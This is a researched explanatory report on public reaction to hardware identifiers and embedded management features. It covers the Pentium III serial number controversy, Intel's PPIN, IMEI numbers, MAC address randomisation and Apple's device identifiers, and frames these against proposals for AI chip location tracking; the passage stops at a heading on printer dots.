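# Public backlash against hardware identifiers and embedded management features

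## Identifiers, management processors and remote controls in hardware

A hardware identifier is a number or cryptographic key fixed in a device that distinguishes it from every other device. An embedded management feature is a component, often a small processor with its own software, that lets someone inspect or control a device regardless of what its main software is doing. Since the 1990s, chipmakers, device makers and governments have put both into computers, phones and other machines, for reasons ranging from deterring thieves to repairing servers remotely. Some of these features met protests and disappeared, including the serial number that Intel put into its Pentium III processor in 1999, while others stayed despite protests. A few, such as the lock that makes a stolen phone useless to the thief, are now features that buyers expect.

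The history matters now because US legislators want AI chips to report their location. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would introduce location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.

### The layers of a computer

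A computer has layers, and each depends on the one below it. The bottom layer is the chips, whose circuits can't be changed after manufacture. The next is firmware, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as software that provides low-level control of the hardware and is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. The operating system, such as Windows or Linux, runs above the firmware and manages programs' access to memory, files and network connections. Applications such as web browsers are at the top, and they are the only layer most people deal with.

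A computer starts up through the layers in the same order. When someone turns it on, the main processor first runs the start-up firmware, called the BIOS or, in its modern form, UEFI. The firmware gets the memory and drives working, finds and loads the operating system and, as NIST explains in its guidelines for servers, passes control to it. The operating system therefore starts on a machine that the firmware has already configured, and it gets much of its description of the hardware from the firmware.

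In addition to the BIOS, a computer has firmware in most of its components, according to the technical guide *Platform Firmware Resiliency*. Drives, network cards and graphics cards all run small programs that their makers wrote. Some computers also contain a management processor, a small separate processor that runs its own firmware and can act independently of the operating system. In servers it is called a baseboard management controller, or BMC. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, notes that BMCs allow remote control even when the system is shut down. The controller keeps running on standby power from the socket after the main processor stops.

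Owners cannot easily see what these lower layers are doing. Antivirus software runs on top of the operating system and can examine only the files and memory that the operating system can reach. A management processor keeps its firmware and working memory elsewhere. The owner's software can request a status report from it but has no independent way to check the answer. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, has warned server operators that BMC firmware is highly privileged and that an intruder who gets into it can control the server while bypassing the usual security tools.

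Removing something from firmware is harder still, because reinstalling the operating system replaces only what is on the drive, and the start-up firmware normally sits in a separate memory chip. Dark Reading's *How FISMA Requirements Relate to Firmware Security* points out that an attacker who has got into the firmware therefore survives a clean reinstallation. Anything the manufacturer put there survives too. Overwriting the firmware directly is risky because an owner can accidentally corrupt the BIOS and leave the PC permanently unable to start, which NIST lists as something an attacker might do deliberately.

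NIST also says that firmware is often permanently installed and cannot be changed. This is truer of cheap sensors than of PCs, because PC makers issue firmware updates. But an update only installs the maker's next version, which is of little help to an owner who wants a feature removed.

### Signing keys and fuses

Owners who try to write their own firmware usually run into a signature check. A digital signature depends on a pair of long numbers, a private key that makes signatures and a public key that can only check them. The manufacturer signs each version of its firmware with a private key that it keeps secret. The device uses its copy of the public key to check the signature, either before installing an update or each time it starts. If anybody has altered the firmware, even by a single bit, the check fails and the device will not run it.

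NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* recommend mechanisms for protecting a computer against "unauthorized changes", and code signing is a standard way to do it. Whoever holds the private signing key decides which changes are authorised, and the computer's owner does not hold that key. A check that keeps a criminal from planting spyware in the firmware therefore also keeps the owner from removing a management feature. A security engineer can correctly see the mechanism as protection, while a hobbyist can just as correctly see it as a restriction.

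The public key needs protection too. If an attacker could replace it, the device would accept firmware that the attacker had signed. Manufacturers therefore often record the key, or a short digest of it, in one-time fuses. Each fuse is a tiny element inside the chip that stores one bit, which a pulse of current changes permanently. Manufacturers also use fuses to store serial numbers and to disable functions permanently. This matters in disputes over unwanted features, because an update can restore a feature that was turned off in firmware but not one that was disabled by a fuse.

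Many devices also contain their own private key, which they use to sign statements about themselves. Designers try to prevent anyone, including the owner, from extracting that key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that anyone who extracted an AI chip's private key could make other chips pose as that chip and so fake its location.

### Five functions

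Embedded features identify, attest, manage, locate or disable, and many do more than one of these.

A hardware identifier lets other people recognise a device over time. A mobile network, for instance, recognises a handset by its IMEI number even after the owner changes the SIM card. The consequences of such an identifier depend on which software can read it and who keeps the records.

Remote attestation is a signed statement from a device to a distant party about the device's identity and the software it runs. A banking app that will not open on a phone with a modified operating system may be relying on it. The device computes a digest of each piece of software as it starts, signs the results with a key that nobody can extract, and sends them to the other party. The recipient can then check which software is running on which hardware without having to trust that software, as *Who Governs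 the Machine?* (2026) explains. In PCs, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which may be a separate chip or a firmware function, usually stores the keys and records the start-up software.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, distinguishes an attester, which produces the evidence, from a verifier, which checks it, and a relying party, which acts on the result. In the banking example these are the phone, a checking service and the bank. The phone's owner is none of them, and much of the argument over attestation starts there. (The word also has an ordinary legal sense. When CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, lists "legal attestations" among the mechanisms that the bill might require, it appears to mean signed declarations by companies.)

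Management means remote administration. Through a baseboard management controller (BMC), a technician in one city can reinstall the operating system on a broken server in another. This function has the most obvious commercial use, because the alternative is to send somebody to the building.

A phone can work out its position from satellites and nearby networks, but a chip in a data centre has no equipment for this. Proposals for AI chips therefore rely on location verification, which checks where a chip is, for instance by timing its replies to servers at known places. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls location verification a key proposal for strengthening export control enforcement.

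Remote disable is the ability to stop a device from working from a distance, either by sending a command or by withholding a permission. The owner of a stolen phone can use it to lock the phone. Newspapers and politicians tend to call it a kill switch, though that name fits a command better than a withheld permission. In 2025 Reuters reported on a plan that relied on permission. Bill Foster, a congressman and former particle physicist, wanted rules that would keep AI chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls.

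The functions depend on one another. Disabling a particular phone requires a way to identify it, and a location is of little use to an inspector who doesn't know which chip it belongs to. People who object to a serial number are therefore often objecting to what someone might later build on it.

### Five questions about any feature

How people receive a hardware function depends on who uses it as well as what it does. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* mentions that, according to two sources, Alphabet tracks the AI chips in its own data centres to guard against theft. Alphabet owns the chips it tracks, so no separate owner can object. If a seller or a government did the same tracking, it would be monitoring the owner.

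These features differ in who can use them, who benefits from them, what their default state is, whether the owner can switch them off, and whether the maker disclosed them before sale. The table roughly compares the everyday examples on these five points, though details vary by product.

| Function and example | Who can use it | Who benefits | Default state | Can the owner switch it off? | Disclosed before sale? |
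|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify: a phone's IMEI number | Networks, and police through them | Networks, police, sometimes a theft victim | On | No | Yes, often on the box |
| Attest: a banking app's check | The app's developer | The bank, and the customer indirectly | Runs when the app requests it | Only by giving up the app | Seldom at the shop |
| Manage: a server's BMC | Anyone with its login details | Administrators | Usually on | In part, by closing its network connection | Yes, as a selling point |
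| Locate: finding a lost phone | The owner, through an account | The owner | On, or offered at set-up | Yes | Yes |
| Disable: locking a stolen phone | The owner, through an account | The owner | Usually on once phone-finding is on | Yes, with the password | Yes |

Who can use a feature depends on how it is managed as well as how it is designed. BMCs are meant for administrators, but CISA warns that organisations often overlook strong credentials, firmware updates and the separation of the controller from other networks. Each of these lapses can give outsiders access to the controller.

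Whether a feature is on or off by default matters a lot because few people change a setting they have never heard of. An off switch is also less useful than it seems if other software can reverse it, or if using it means giving up something important. Owner control, meaning the owner's practical ability to read, switch off or replace the feature, is therefore the sensible thing to assess. In the banking app example, customers are formally free to modify their phones if they go without the app, but most will not regard that as much of a choice.

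An unpopular feature is a backdoor only if it provides a way into a system that bypasses the normal access controls and is hidden from the owner. Critics often use the word for any management processor, including a documented one with a login, but the definition would cover only something hidden, such as an undocumented password. The distinction is hard to apply from outside because owners cannot inspect most firmware, so they cannot easily check a maker's assurance that nothing is hidden there.

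### Whose objections count

News reports of a "public backlash" can refer to quite different groups of people. There are enough consumers to hurt sales, but they buy a whole laptop or phone and can seldom refuse one component of it. They rarely find these features themselves, and instead hear of them from journalists, campaign groups or technicians (security researchers, free-software developers and repairers who take products apart). Technicians are too few to hurt sales, but they have influence because they can show what a feature does and sometimes find a way to turn it off.

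Corporate buyers often want the features those two groups dislike. A company with thousands of laptops has good reason to identify, attest and manage all of them. A NIST supply-chain project, for example, covers how organisations can verify computer components on delivery and during use. Because corporate buyers place large orders, a manufacturer may keep a feature for them and sell the same chip to households.

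Legislators may demand that a company remove a feature or, as Foster proposed, require it to add one. A foreign state worries that another government could use the feature against it or its companies. A setting that satisfies a privacy campaigner does not address that worry if the state suspects that the maker could override the setting, but the state can stop buying the product.

### Withdrawn, changed, tolerated or accepted

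Disputes over these features can end in four ways. A feature is *withdrawn* when the company or government behind it removes it from new products, or drops the plan before launch, and does not bring the same function back under another name. A promise to remove it does not count until products ship without it. A feature is *changed but kept* when the function survives but objections changed the answer to at least one of the five questions, for instance because the maker now ships it switched off or has limited who can use it.

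A feature is *tolerated* when it stays largely unchanged, informed critics still object, and most buyers keep buying the product. It is *accepted* when people who know what it does ask for it, choose it, or leave it on although they could easily turn it off. Neither sales figures nor a lack of complaints can distinguish tolerance from acceptance. A person who buys a computer buys everything inside it, and many owners have never heard of the management processor in their machine, so they can hardly have agreed to it.

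An outcome applies to a particular group at a particular time. Corporate buyers may accept a feature that technicians tolerate, and a maker may change a feature to calm its critics, then withdraw it a year later.

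## The Pentium III serial number, 1999 to 2000

On 20 January 1999 Intel announced that every Pentium III, its next processor for personal computers, would have a serial number that software could read. Intel made about 85 per cent of the world's computer processors at the time, so the plan would soon have put such a number in most new PCs. Five days later privacy groups called for a boycott, and within hours Intel changed the plan so that the number would be off by default. In the spring of 2000 it confirmed that its next generation of chips would have no serial number.

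### How software read the number

Intel presented the number as an ordinary serial number in electronic form. *Intel Pentium III* (Shimpi, 1999) quoted the company's explanation that the factory programmed it into the silicon instead of placing it on the outside of the product. Software could therefore read it without anyone opening the computer.

A program read the serial number with CPUID, an instruction that software already used to identify the Intel chip it was running on. The program put a value into a register (a small storage slot inside the processor), ran CPUID, and read the result from the registers. Intel (1999) described the steps in an application note for programmers. With the value 1, CPUID returned a 32-bit processor signature, which gave the chip's family, model and revision. With the value 3, it returned two more 32-bit pieces, which the program joined to the signature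 to make a 96-bit number. Chips of the same model and revision had the same signature, so only the last 64 bits could differ between them, but 64 bits allow about 18 billion billion values. CPUID needed no special privileges, so any application could run it.

To block reading, software set a single bit in one of the processor's control registers. The bit stayed set until the processor reset, which in practice meant restarting the computer. While it was set, CPUID behaved as if the chip had no serial number. Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel* described the lack of a command for switching the number back on as a security measure that kept hostile programs from quietly undoing the owner's choice. But each restart cleared the bit, so software had to block the number again every time the computer started.

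The serial number stayed in the chip until a program read it, but press reports made it sound more active. *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), an American Civil Liberties Union news item that drew on the Washington Post, described a PC that would "automatically pump out" its number whenever it was online. A website could obtain the number only by getting the visitor to download and run a program that read it and sent it back. Intel (1999) told users in the read-me file for its control software that almost all browsers would warn them before such a download. The warning gave some protection, but a visitor who wanted what the site was offering had a good reason to click through it.

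### The gap at start-up

Owners were supposed to control the number with a small Windows program, the control utility. Brian Gladman, technology policy adviser to the civil liberties group Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK), worked through what would happen on a PC that followed Intel's recommendations. As Gladman (1999), in *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, described it, the order of events was the problem:

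1. The owner turns on the PC. The reset has removed any earlier block, so software can read the number.
2. The BIOS runs. Some PCs had a BIOS setting that could block the number at this point, but Intel recommended that manufacturers leave reading enabled.
3. Windows loads, and with it any program that has asked to run at start-up.
4. The control utility runs and blocks the number.

Windows itself, and any program that started before the utility, could read the number regardless of the owner's setting. An installer could easily add a component that did this during start-up. Software installations commonly ended with a restart, so the owner would notice nothing odd. The program could then save the number and use it long after the utility's icon showed that reading was off.

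Gladman thought the utility would deter ethical software companies but hardly anyone else. A block in the BIOS would be much stronger, because it took effect before Windows loaded and a company that tampered with the BIOS risked wrecking its customer's computer. He expected it to deter all software suppliers, but not malicious hackers, virus writers, police or intelligence agencies. He also thought that reading the number against an owner's wishes would almost certainly be a crime in Britain under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, but noted that the people most likely to do it ignored such laws or were exempt from them.

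George Alfs, an Intel manager, told Computerworld New Zealand that some PC makers had agreed to include the BIOS setting for turning off the serial number and others had not. Intel wanted the number left on so that customers who had a use for it would not have to change the BIOS setting themselves, but this left the number exposed during start-up for everyone else.

The operating system could have disabled the serial number earlier. The kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, does this while setting up the processor, before ordinary programs run. Its developers named the function "squash_the_stupid_serial_number". In June 2025 Darwish proposed a more sober name and a comment explaining that the code disables the number by default for privacy.

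### Whether it made transactions safer

Intel promoted the serial number to the public mainly as a way to make online shopping more secure. A bank or shop could record the serial number of a customer's PC and refuse anyone who logged in from a different one. A thief who had stolen the password would then need the number too.

In *Intel's Processor ID*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) argued that this would not work because a website could not read the number directly from the chip. He compared it to a national identity card that shopkeepers may not examine, so they have to ask the customer for the number and believe the answer. The Pentium III's number was unalterable, but someone who controlled the PC could change the operating system to intercept the request and return a false number, which the website could not detect. A chip that signed its answers with a secret key might have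 solved this, but the Pentium III had no such key.

The number was not much of a secret either, because every site that asked for it received the same one. Praxagora (1999) pointed out that a dishonest administrator at one site could use a customer's number to pose as that customer at another. Scott Bradner made a simpler objection in *Identify the user, not the processor* (1999), a Network World column that IT World Canada also ran. He argued that a shop needs to know who is buying, but the number identifies a processor, and people move between computers.

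Schneier showed that the number could not prove anything by itself, but it would still have stopped a thief who had only a password. Intel claimed little more than this in its technical documents. The application note recommended combining the number with "other qualifiers" and told programmers not to assume that it was unique, since a processor running outside its specifications might report a wrong or duplicate one. Gladman also accepted that the number could add a layer of protection against fraud, but he expected little from it until PCs and their software became more secure.

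The serial number was better suited to tracking people, which its critics feared, than to the use Intel advertised, because tracking required much less reliability. A company could match customer records from several websites even if a few visitors forged their numbers, as long as most reported theirs honestly. Schneier compared the number to the Clipper chip, the US government's encryption chip with built-in access for investigators, arguing that criminals would get round the system and people who knew no better would lose their privacy.

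Websites could already recognise returning visitors with cookies, small files stored on the visitor's computer. But one site's cookie was useless to another, as Barry Steinhardt of the ACLU noted, while a processor number would be the same on every site. Gladman was particularly concerned about people who used pseudonyms, including those who wrote about politics under repressive governments. They often worked from a single PC, so its number could link the names they had kept separate.

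The number could also tie software to one machine. Intel said it could stop people from installing a single copy of a program on several PCs, according to CNN's *Privacy groups to announce boycott of Intel products* (1999). *Hardware-Based ID, Rights Management, and Trusted Systems* (2000), by the law professor Jonathan Weinberg, described common identifiers of this kind as a straightforward way for publishers to check requests for digital works. Gladman granted that less piracy might benefit honest customers, but he worried more about those who bought a new PC and found that the software would not run until they completed a long re-registration.

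### The uses Gladman and Schneier accepted

Gladman listed several benefits of a processor number. A company with many PCs could keep track of them more easily and control more closely which machines handled critical information. The number could also help to trace stolen chips and expose traders who ran cheap processors above their rated speed and sold the PCs as faster models.

Schneier rejected every use Intel had proposed for the number, but he thought tracing stolen chips was the one good reason to have it. Processors were so valuable that thieves hijacked the trucks carrying them, and drivers sometimes died. He argued that the market for stolen chips would disappear if manufacturers and buyers could check a chip against a database of stolen numbers. Forgery matters less here than on the web, because buyers who have the chip can test it on a computer they trust.

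Intel said that it would not adopt Schneier's scheme for tracking stolen chips by serial number. It also promised not to record which customers had which numbers, and to refuse any offer to develop such a list. That promise was a sensible answer to the privacy groups, but it did not rule out Schneier's scheme, which needed the numbers of stolen chips but no information about honest buyers. The scheme had a clear public benefit, yet Intel instead promoted a use that cryptographers thought unsound.

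### The boycott and Intel's concession

Intel had been discussing the serial number with Junkbusters, a New Jersey company that lobbied on privacy and related issues, for several weeks before the dispute became public. Intel announced the serial number on Wednesday 20 January. On Friday Representative Edward Markey, the senior Democrat on the House consumer protection subcommittee, urged Intel to reconsider. On Monday 25 January, Junkbusters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, called for a boycott of Intel products, with Privacy International as a partner. They changed the "Intel Inside" logo to read "Big Brother Inside". Jason Catlett, the president of Junkbusters, called the chips already made "toxic hardware" and wanted Intel to destroy them.

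Intel made a concession about four hours later, according to the Associated Press' *Intel to change Pentium III due to privacy concerns* (1999). Under the original plan, owners could turn the number off, but it would come back on at every restart. Intel now promised free software that would keep it off unless the owner turned it on. CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999) reported that Intel's shares still rose slightly that day.

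The timing may have helped the campaigners. That same Monday, a US official was beginning talks in Europe to persuade the European Union that American privacy protection was adequate. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, was pressing online companies on privacy and was due to face Intel in an antitrust trial in March. Intel did not cite any of this. Its spokesman Howard High said only that the company had addressed "a fairly consistent concern".

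CBS News' *Intel Bows To Privacy Concerns* reported that Intel would turn the feature off by default in chips that it had not yet produced, but the concession changed only the default setting of the utility. Intel's own read-me file stated that the number was on until someone installed the utility, and that the "vast majority" of Pentium III systems shipped with it enabled. David Banisar of EPIC also objected that a website could refuse entry to visitors who would not disclose their number, which no default setting could prevent.

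On 28 January the ACLU, the Center for Democracy and Technology and two consumer groups wrote to Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett. They supported better security for online commerce but asked him to reconsider the number "whether the default is on or off". Tech Monitor reported that boycott organisers met Intel executives for two hours that day and left unsatisfied. They wanted Intel to disable the feature in the chips themselves. *Intel Chip ID and Privacy* (Brand, 1999) reported that an Arizona legislator then planned a ban on the chip. The boycotters also extended their call to any PC maker that shipped the number, according to The Irish Times' *Intel inside may put privacy offside*.

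In mid-February, Intel said that many makers of consumer PCs were shipping them with the utility set to off, and that the utility was not an issue for corporate customers. Catlett told CNNfn, in *Pentium III battle persists* (1999), that this exposed the January promise as "sleight of hand", because PC makers, not Intel, had always controlled the setting. High replied that every buyer would be able to get the utility, whether on the hard drive, on a CD or from Intel. Both men were describing the same arrangement, in which Intel provided the utility but could not promise that the number would be off when the customer first turned on the PC.

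### Attacks on the switch

Days before the chip's launch on 26 February, the German computer magazine c't reported that its processor expert, Andreas Stiller, had found a way for software to turn the number back on without the owner's knowledge, although Intel had said that only a restart could do so. Intel replied that the method worked in theory but that nobody had demonstrated it. Its spokesman Tom Waldrop added that the utility checked the number every 15 seconds and switched it off again if necessary. A program could still read the number between checks.

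The privacy groups had meanwhile turned to the FTC. The Christian Science Monitor's *New computer chip* reported that EPIC was drafting a request for a recall. The Center for Democracy and Technology and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse filed a complaint accusing Intel of unfair and deceptive trade practices for promoting the number as a security feature without mentioning privacy. Tech Monitor reported that they wanted an immediate halt to Pentium III shipments. They also asked the FTC to stop manufacturers from selling PCs with the chip unless the number was securely disabled. The FTC indicated it would take the complaint seriously. No recall followed, but IBM decided to disable the number in the BIOS of its own machines, giving its customers the stronger protection that Gladman had recommended.

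On 10 March, the Canadian privacy company Zero-Knowledge Systems (1999) gave a public demonstration. Visitors to its website could run a small program that obtained their serial number and put it in a cookie, even though Intel's utility indicated that the number was off. The company sold privacy software and clearly stood to gain from the publicity, but anyone with a Pentium III could try the test.

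John Markoff reported in the New York Times on 29 April that an Intel executive had described the demonstration program to Symantec, the maker of Norton antivirus software, as "hostile code". Symantec agreed that it met the definition of a Trojan horse, a malicious program that poses as a harmless one, and Norton began to warn visitors to the site. *Intel & Symantec v. ZKS?* (Geiger, 1999), a post to a cryptography mailing list, reproduces part of the article. The classification was defensible because the program did defeat a privacy setting, but the warning covered only that program and did not fix the weakness in the utility.

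The backlash does not appear to have hurt sales. The Buffalo News (1999) reported in March that the Pentium III was selling slightly ahead of Intel's forecasts. Most buyers were businesses, which cared less about privacy and more about network security, so the serial number could even be a selling point. That month Intel was still advertising a "selectable" serial number in the Pentium III Xeon, its version for servers and workstations.

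### Who should decide

Gladman thought much of the argument over the number's benefits and risks missed the point, which was who had the right to accept the risks in return for the benefits. He held that this right belonged to the PC's owner alone. Intel had made the choice for millions of people by building in the feature without adequate consultation, and he thought this was wrong even if the benefits turned out to be large.

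He did not object in principle to a serial number. He asked PC makers to provide BIOS control of the number and ship machines with it disabled, and he asked software companies to seek permission before reading it and disclose what they did with it. He sympathised with the boycott but did not join it, preferring to keep talking to Intel, whose staff had helped him with the report.

Intel answered that the customer did decide. The utility let owners turn the number off, and the company's read-me advised them to do so if an application worried them. In the South China Morning Post's *Intel retreats on IDs for chips*, Waldrop compared the number to a driver's licence or credit card. He said that identifying oneself always raises a privacy question, which people have to weigh against more secure transactions. This would have been a good answer if the utility had worked reliably. People know when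 they show a driver's licence, but a program could read the processor number during start-up without the owner ever finding out.

Intel's record on disclosure did not help it. The Register's *Unique serial number exists in all 25 micron Intel chips* reported that some earlier processors also contained the circuitry. Intel confirmed that it had put a prototype into some Pentium II and Celeron chips for testing. It had disabled the prototype during manufacture, except in one batch that shipped with the feature on, which buyers had no reason to suspect.

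Gladman's proposals would have stopped software from reading the number secretly, but they would have done little to answer Banisar's objection. Even a perfect switch would not have protected customers if banks and shops had required the number for service. The boycotters therefore had a reason to insist on removal, although the harm they feared depended on websites and software companies adopting the number.

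### The decision to drop it

In April 2000 Wired reported, citing an anonymous source at Intel, that the company's next processor design, code-named Willamette, would omit the processor serial number because the gains did not outweigh the bad reputation. On 28 April, McCoy (2000), in *Intel disables ID tracking in chips*, already described the end of a year-long battle with privacy advocates. Intel confirmed the decision publicly within days. Nextgov's *Intel* (2000) reported that the company would stop putting serial numbers on its processors, starting with Willamette.

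Intel denied that pressure from privacy groups had made it drop the serial number, though a spokesman admitted to "an element of negativity" around it, according to The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000). He and his colleagues said that security companies had not adopted the number and that newer technologies, including those from an industry group called the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, were better suited to security and to tracking equipment. Microsoft said that it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had. The Register doubted the technical explanation, since most of the alternatives Intel listed were older than the Pentium III. It also believed that the number had never threatened anyone's privacy and that Intel had simply handled it badly.

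Intel's explanation and the campaigners' can both be true. Almost nobody used the feature, so it was not worth even a modest amount of bad publicity. The publicity may also be part of the reason so few used it, because a software company that required the number in 1999 would have faced the same criticism as Intel. The sales figures suggest that consumers did not punish Intel by refusing to buy its processors, so the campaign probably affected the company's reputation and the firms that might have built products around the number.

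The decision announced in 2000 covered Willamette and later designs. Intel did not recall the Pentium IIIs it had sold, and NT Compatible's *Intel to phase out serial number feature* reports that the company then planned to keep using the number in that chip. Willamette went on sale as the Pentium 4, and Intel's programming manual, reproduced in *CPUID*, states that neither that chip nor later ones support the number. Intel did eventually give some server processors a different readable number.

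## Device identifiers that stayed in use

The Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN), which Intel later gave its server chips, has lasted much longer than the Pentium III's serial number. So have the IMEI number of a mobile phone, the MAC address of a network card and the yellow dots that many colour laser printers add to each page. Phones still have a factory MAC address but now mostly hide it. Similarly, Apple kept a device identifier for other purposes but stopped apps from reading it.

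### Intel's server processor number

PPIN is a 64-bit number that Intel sets in the factory. It first appeared in the Ivy Bridge generation of Xeon server chips, and AMD's server chips have an equivalent. In *mcelog*, a proposal to add the number to Linux's hardware error records, the Intel engineer Tony Luck (2016) explained that operators of large data centres wanted a way to tell which processor was producing errors. Intel can also trace the number to a factory and production run, which helps when many chips develop the same fault.

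The processor keeps PPIN in a register that only privileged software, such as the operating system's kernel, can read. A second register controls access with an enable bit and a lock bit. Intel's *Model-Specific Registers (MSRs)*, a chapter of its manual for developers, gives the rules:

- Both bits start at 0. The number is off, and an attempt to read it causes a fault, which hands control to the operating system.
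- If privileged software sets the enable bit to 1, it can read the number.
- While the enable bit is 0, privileged software can set the lock bit to 1. The number then stays off until the processor resets.

The number can be locked only while it is off, because the lock bit cannot be set while the enable bit is 1. Intel recommended that the BIOS offer a menu option for turning the number on. An inventory program would then read the number once, turn it off and lock it in that state.

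| | Pentium III serial number | PPIN |
|---|---|---|
| Software that can read it | Any program | The kernel, and programs to which the kernel passes it |
| State after a reset | On | Off |
| State that software can lock until the next reset | Off | Off |

Luck told other Linux developers that the lock existed because of the "huge stink" over the 1999 number. But the Pentium III also had a bit that was supposed to block reading of the number until a restart. The more important changes were the default setting and the need for privileged access, which prevents a program downloaded from a website from reading PPIN without administrator rights.

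When Linux starts on a supported chip where PPIN is off but unlocked, it turns the number on, partly undoing the default. Henrique de Moraes Holschuh, a Linux developer, objected that Intel had meant owners to opt in. He wanted Linux to enable the number only when an administrator asked for it, and otherwise to lock it off. Luck answered that people who cared should use the BIOS option. The maintainers merged Luck's patch on the day Holschuh first objected.

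In *PPIN (Protected Processor Inventory Number) updates*, Luck (2022) proposed a file from which an administrator could read the number at any time, and called an inventory number that appeared only after an error "user hostile". He acknowledged the privacy concerns but noted that only server chips had the number enabled, and that the firmware in finished desktops and laptops locked it off. Borislav Petkov, who reviewed the change, did not accept either point as a safeguard, since Intel could change its products and Linux should not rely on the BIOS. He was persuaded because an administrator could already read the register directly, so the file gave nobody new access.

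An owner's ability to hide PPIN depends on the firmware. Lenovo Press' *Enabling PPIN on ThinkSystem Servers* (2024) shows the menu option but notes that some machines hide the option and have the number on by default. Lin and Rudolph's *soc/intel/xeon_sp* code for coreboot, an open-source replacement for the BIOS, turns the number off and locks it before the operating system starts. Customers who rent part of a server may not see the number. Beulich (2019) changed Xen, a program that runs several virtual machines on one computer, so that PPIN appears locked off in each virtual machine.

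No public protest seems to have followed. Luck wondered about this in 2016, when the number had already been in three generations of chips, and asked whether privacy campaigners read Intel's manuals from cover to cover. Holschuh very much doubted it. He also thought Intel had handled privacy well, and that anyone who complained about the number's mere existence would look unreasonable. The closest thing to a protest is probably *CPU serial numbers*, a discussion on the forum of the privacy-focused operating system Whonix about how to hide PPIN. Data-centre operators asked for the number and use it, which is fairly strong evidence that they accept it. Everyone else's silence is weaker evidence of acceptance, because few people knew about the number.

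### The IMEI number of a mobile phone

An IMEI has 15 digits. The first eight identify the model, the next six identify the individual handset, and the last is a check digit for detecting typing errors. The mobile network can request the number from the phone, and the owner can see it by dialling *#06#. Some Android apps could also read it with the user's permission, until Google blocked ordinary apps from reading it in 2019 with Android 10.

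The SIM card identifies the subscriber, so networks can bill a customer without the IMEI. They use the IMEI to recognise the type of handset, to identify a phone that makes an emergency call without a SIM, and to block stolen phones. Blocking works only if thieves cannot easily change the number, so some countries forbid tampering with it. Britain made unauthorised reprogramming a crime in 2002. An owner can keep the IMEI from most apps but not from the network.

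A mobile operator already knows which subscriber is using a phone and which mast it is connected to, so the IMEI mainly lets the operator follow a handset across SIM changes. That is useful to the police and dangerous for someone who changed SIMs to avoid them. Even so, the IMEI never attracted a boycott like the one against the Pentium III. Its main users are companies that could track the phone without it, and its best-known use protects owners against theft.

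### MAC addresses and why phones now change them

A network card's MAC address lets the local network deliver data to the right machine. In the usual 48-bit form, the first 24 bits identify the manufacturer and the last 24 the individual card. Zúñiga, Bernardos and Andersdotter (2025), in *State of Affairs for Randomized and Changing Media Access Control (MAC) Addresses*, note that anyone who can receive a Wi-Fi device's radio signal can see its address. The listener does not have to join the network or run any software on the device.

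Phones that were not connected to a network used to reveal their addresses in the messages they sent to look for one. Companies used these addresses to follow shoppers. Engadget's *Security change in iOS 8 enhances consumer privacy* (2014) gives the example of Euclid Analytics, which collected phone signals in shopping malls, and 9to5Mac mentions a similar experiment at the department store Nordstrom. In August 2013 The Independent reported that bins in London were tracking passing smartphones.

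Each device on a network needs a different address, but it doesn't have to keep that address for life. The MAC format has a bit that marks an address as locally chosen instead of factory-assigned. A phone can set this bit and fill in 46 of the remaining bits at random, which gives about 70 trillion possible addresses.

Starting with iOS 8, which Apple unveiled in June 2014, iPhones used random addresses while looking for networks and their real address when they joined one. Apple said little about the change, which became widely known through a Twitter post. *Apple's privacy moves underscore its distaste for the advertising world* (Griffith, 2014) described it as the latest of many decisions to put customers' privacy ahead of advertisers' wish for data. Apple made most of its money from devices, so it could annoy the companies that tracked shoppers without much harm to its business.

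Government surveillance also prompted work on device addresses. A workshop on protecting the internet from pervasive monitoring led to a tutorial in July 2014 for the IEEE committee that writes the Wi-Fi and Ethernet standards. Four days later, the committee set up a study group on privacy. Engineers then tested random addresses at three standards meetings between November 2014 and March 2015. Zúñiga and colleagues report that the chance of two devices picking the same address was negligible. The trials also showed that other identifiers, such as one that a device sends when it asks for an internet address, could still identify a person.

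Phone makers later extended the protection to network connections. Since Android 10 and iOS 14, phones by default use a different random address for each new network they join. Apple now keeps that address fixed on networks with good security and changes it every two weeks on open or weakly protected ones. Owners can switch back to the factory address, though Apple then displays a privacy warning.

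Hiding the address causes problems for people who run networks, since many of them used MAC addresses to recognise approved devices. Apple's *Accommodating Private Wi-Fi Addresses on your School Network* acknowledges that schools sometimes have to turn the feature off on devices they manage. Standards groups have been working since 2019 on ways to keep such services running without the permanent address. Phones that hide the factory address still keep it, and skilled trackers can also recognise a device by other details of how it communicates.

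### Apple's device identifier for apps

Apple gave each iPhone a unique device identifier, or UDID, a 40-character string computed from the serial number and other hardware numbers. Any app could read it without the owner's permission. Developers used it to recognise returning customers, and advertising companies used it to combine records from different apps. The owner could not reset it, so companies could keep tracking the same phone across apps, as critics had feared they would do across websites with the Pentium III serial number.

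In December 2010 the Wall Street Journal tested 101 popular smartphone apps and found that 56 sent the phone's unique identifier to other companies without the user's knowledge or consent. Users sued Apple within days. In 2011, probably because of the press reports and lawsuits, Apple told developers that it would phase out their access to its device identifier, the UDID. From May 2013 it refused new apps and updates that used it. Some developers had switched to the MAC address, so in 2013 Apple made iOS 7 give every app the same dummy address.

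In 2012 Apple introduced an advertising identifier that, like the unique device identifier (UDID), let companies recognise a device across apps, but the owner could reset it. Since 2021 apps have had to ask permission before reading it. The UDID is still used for tasks such as registering test devices and managing company phones.

### Yellow dots on colour printouts

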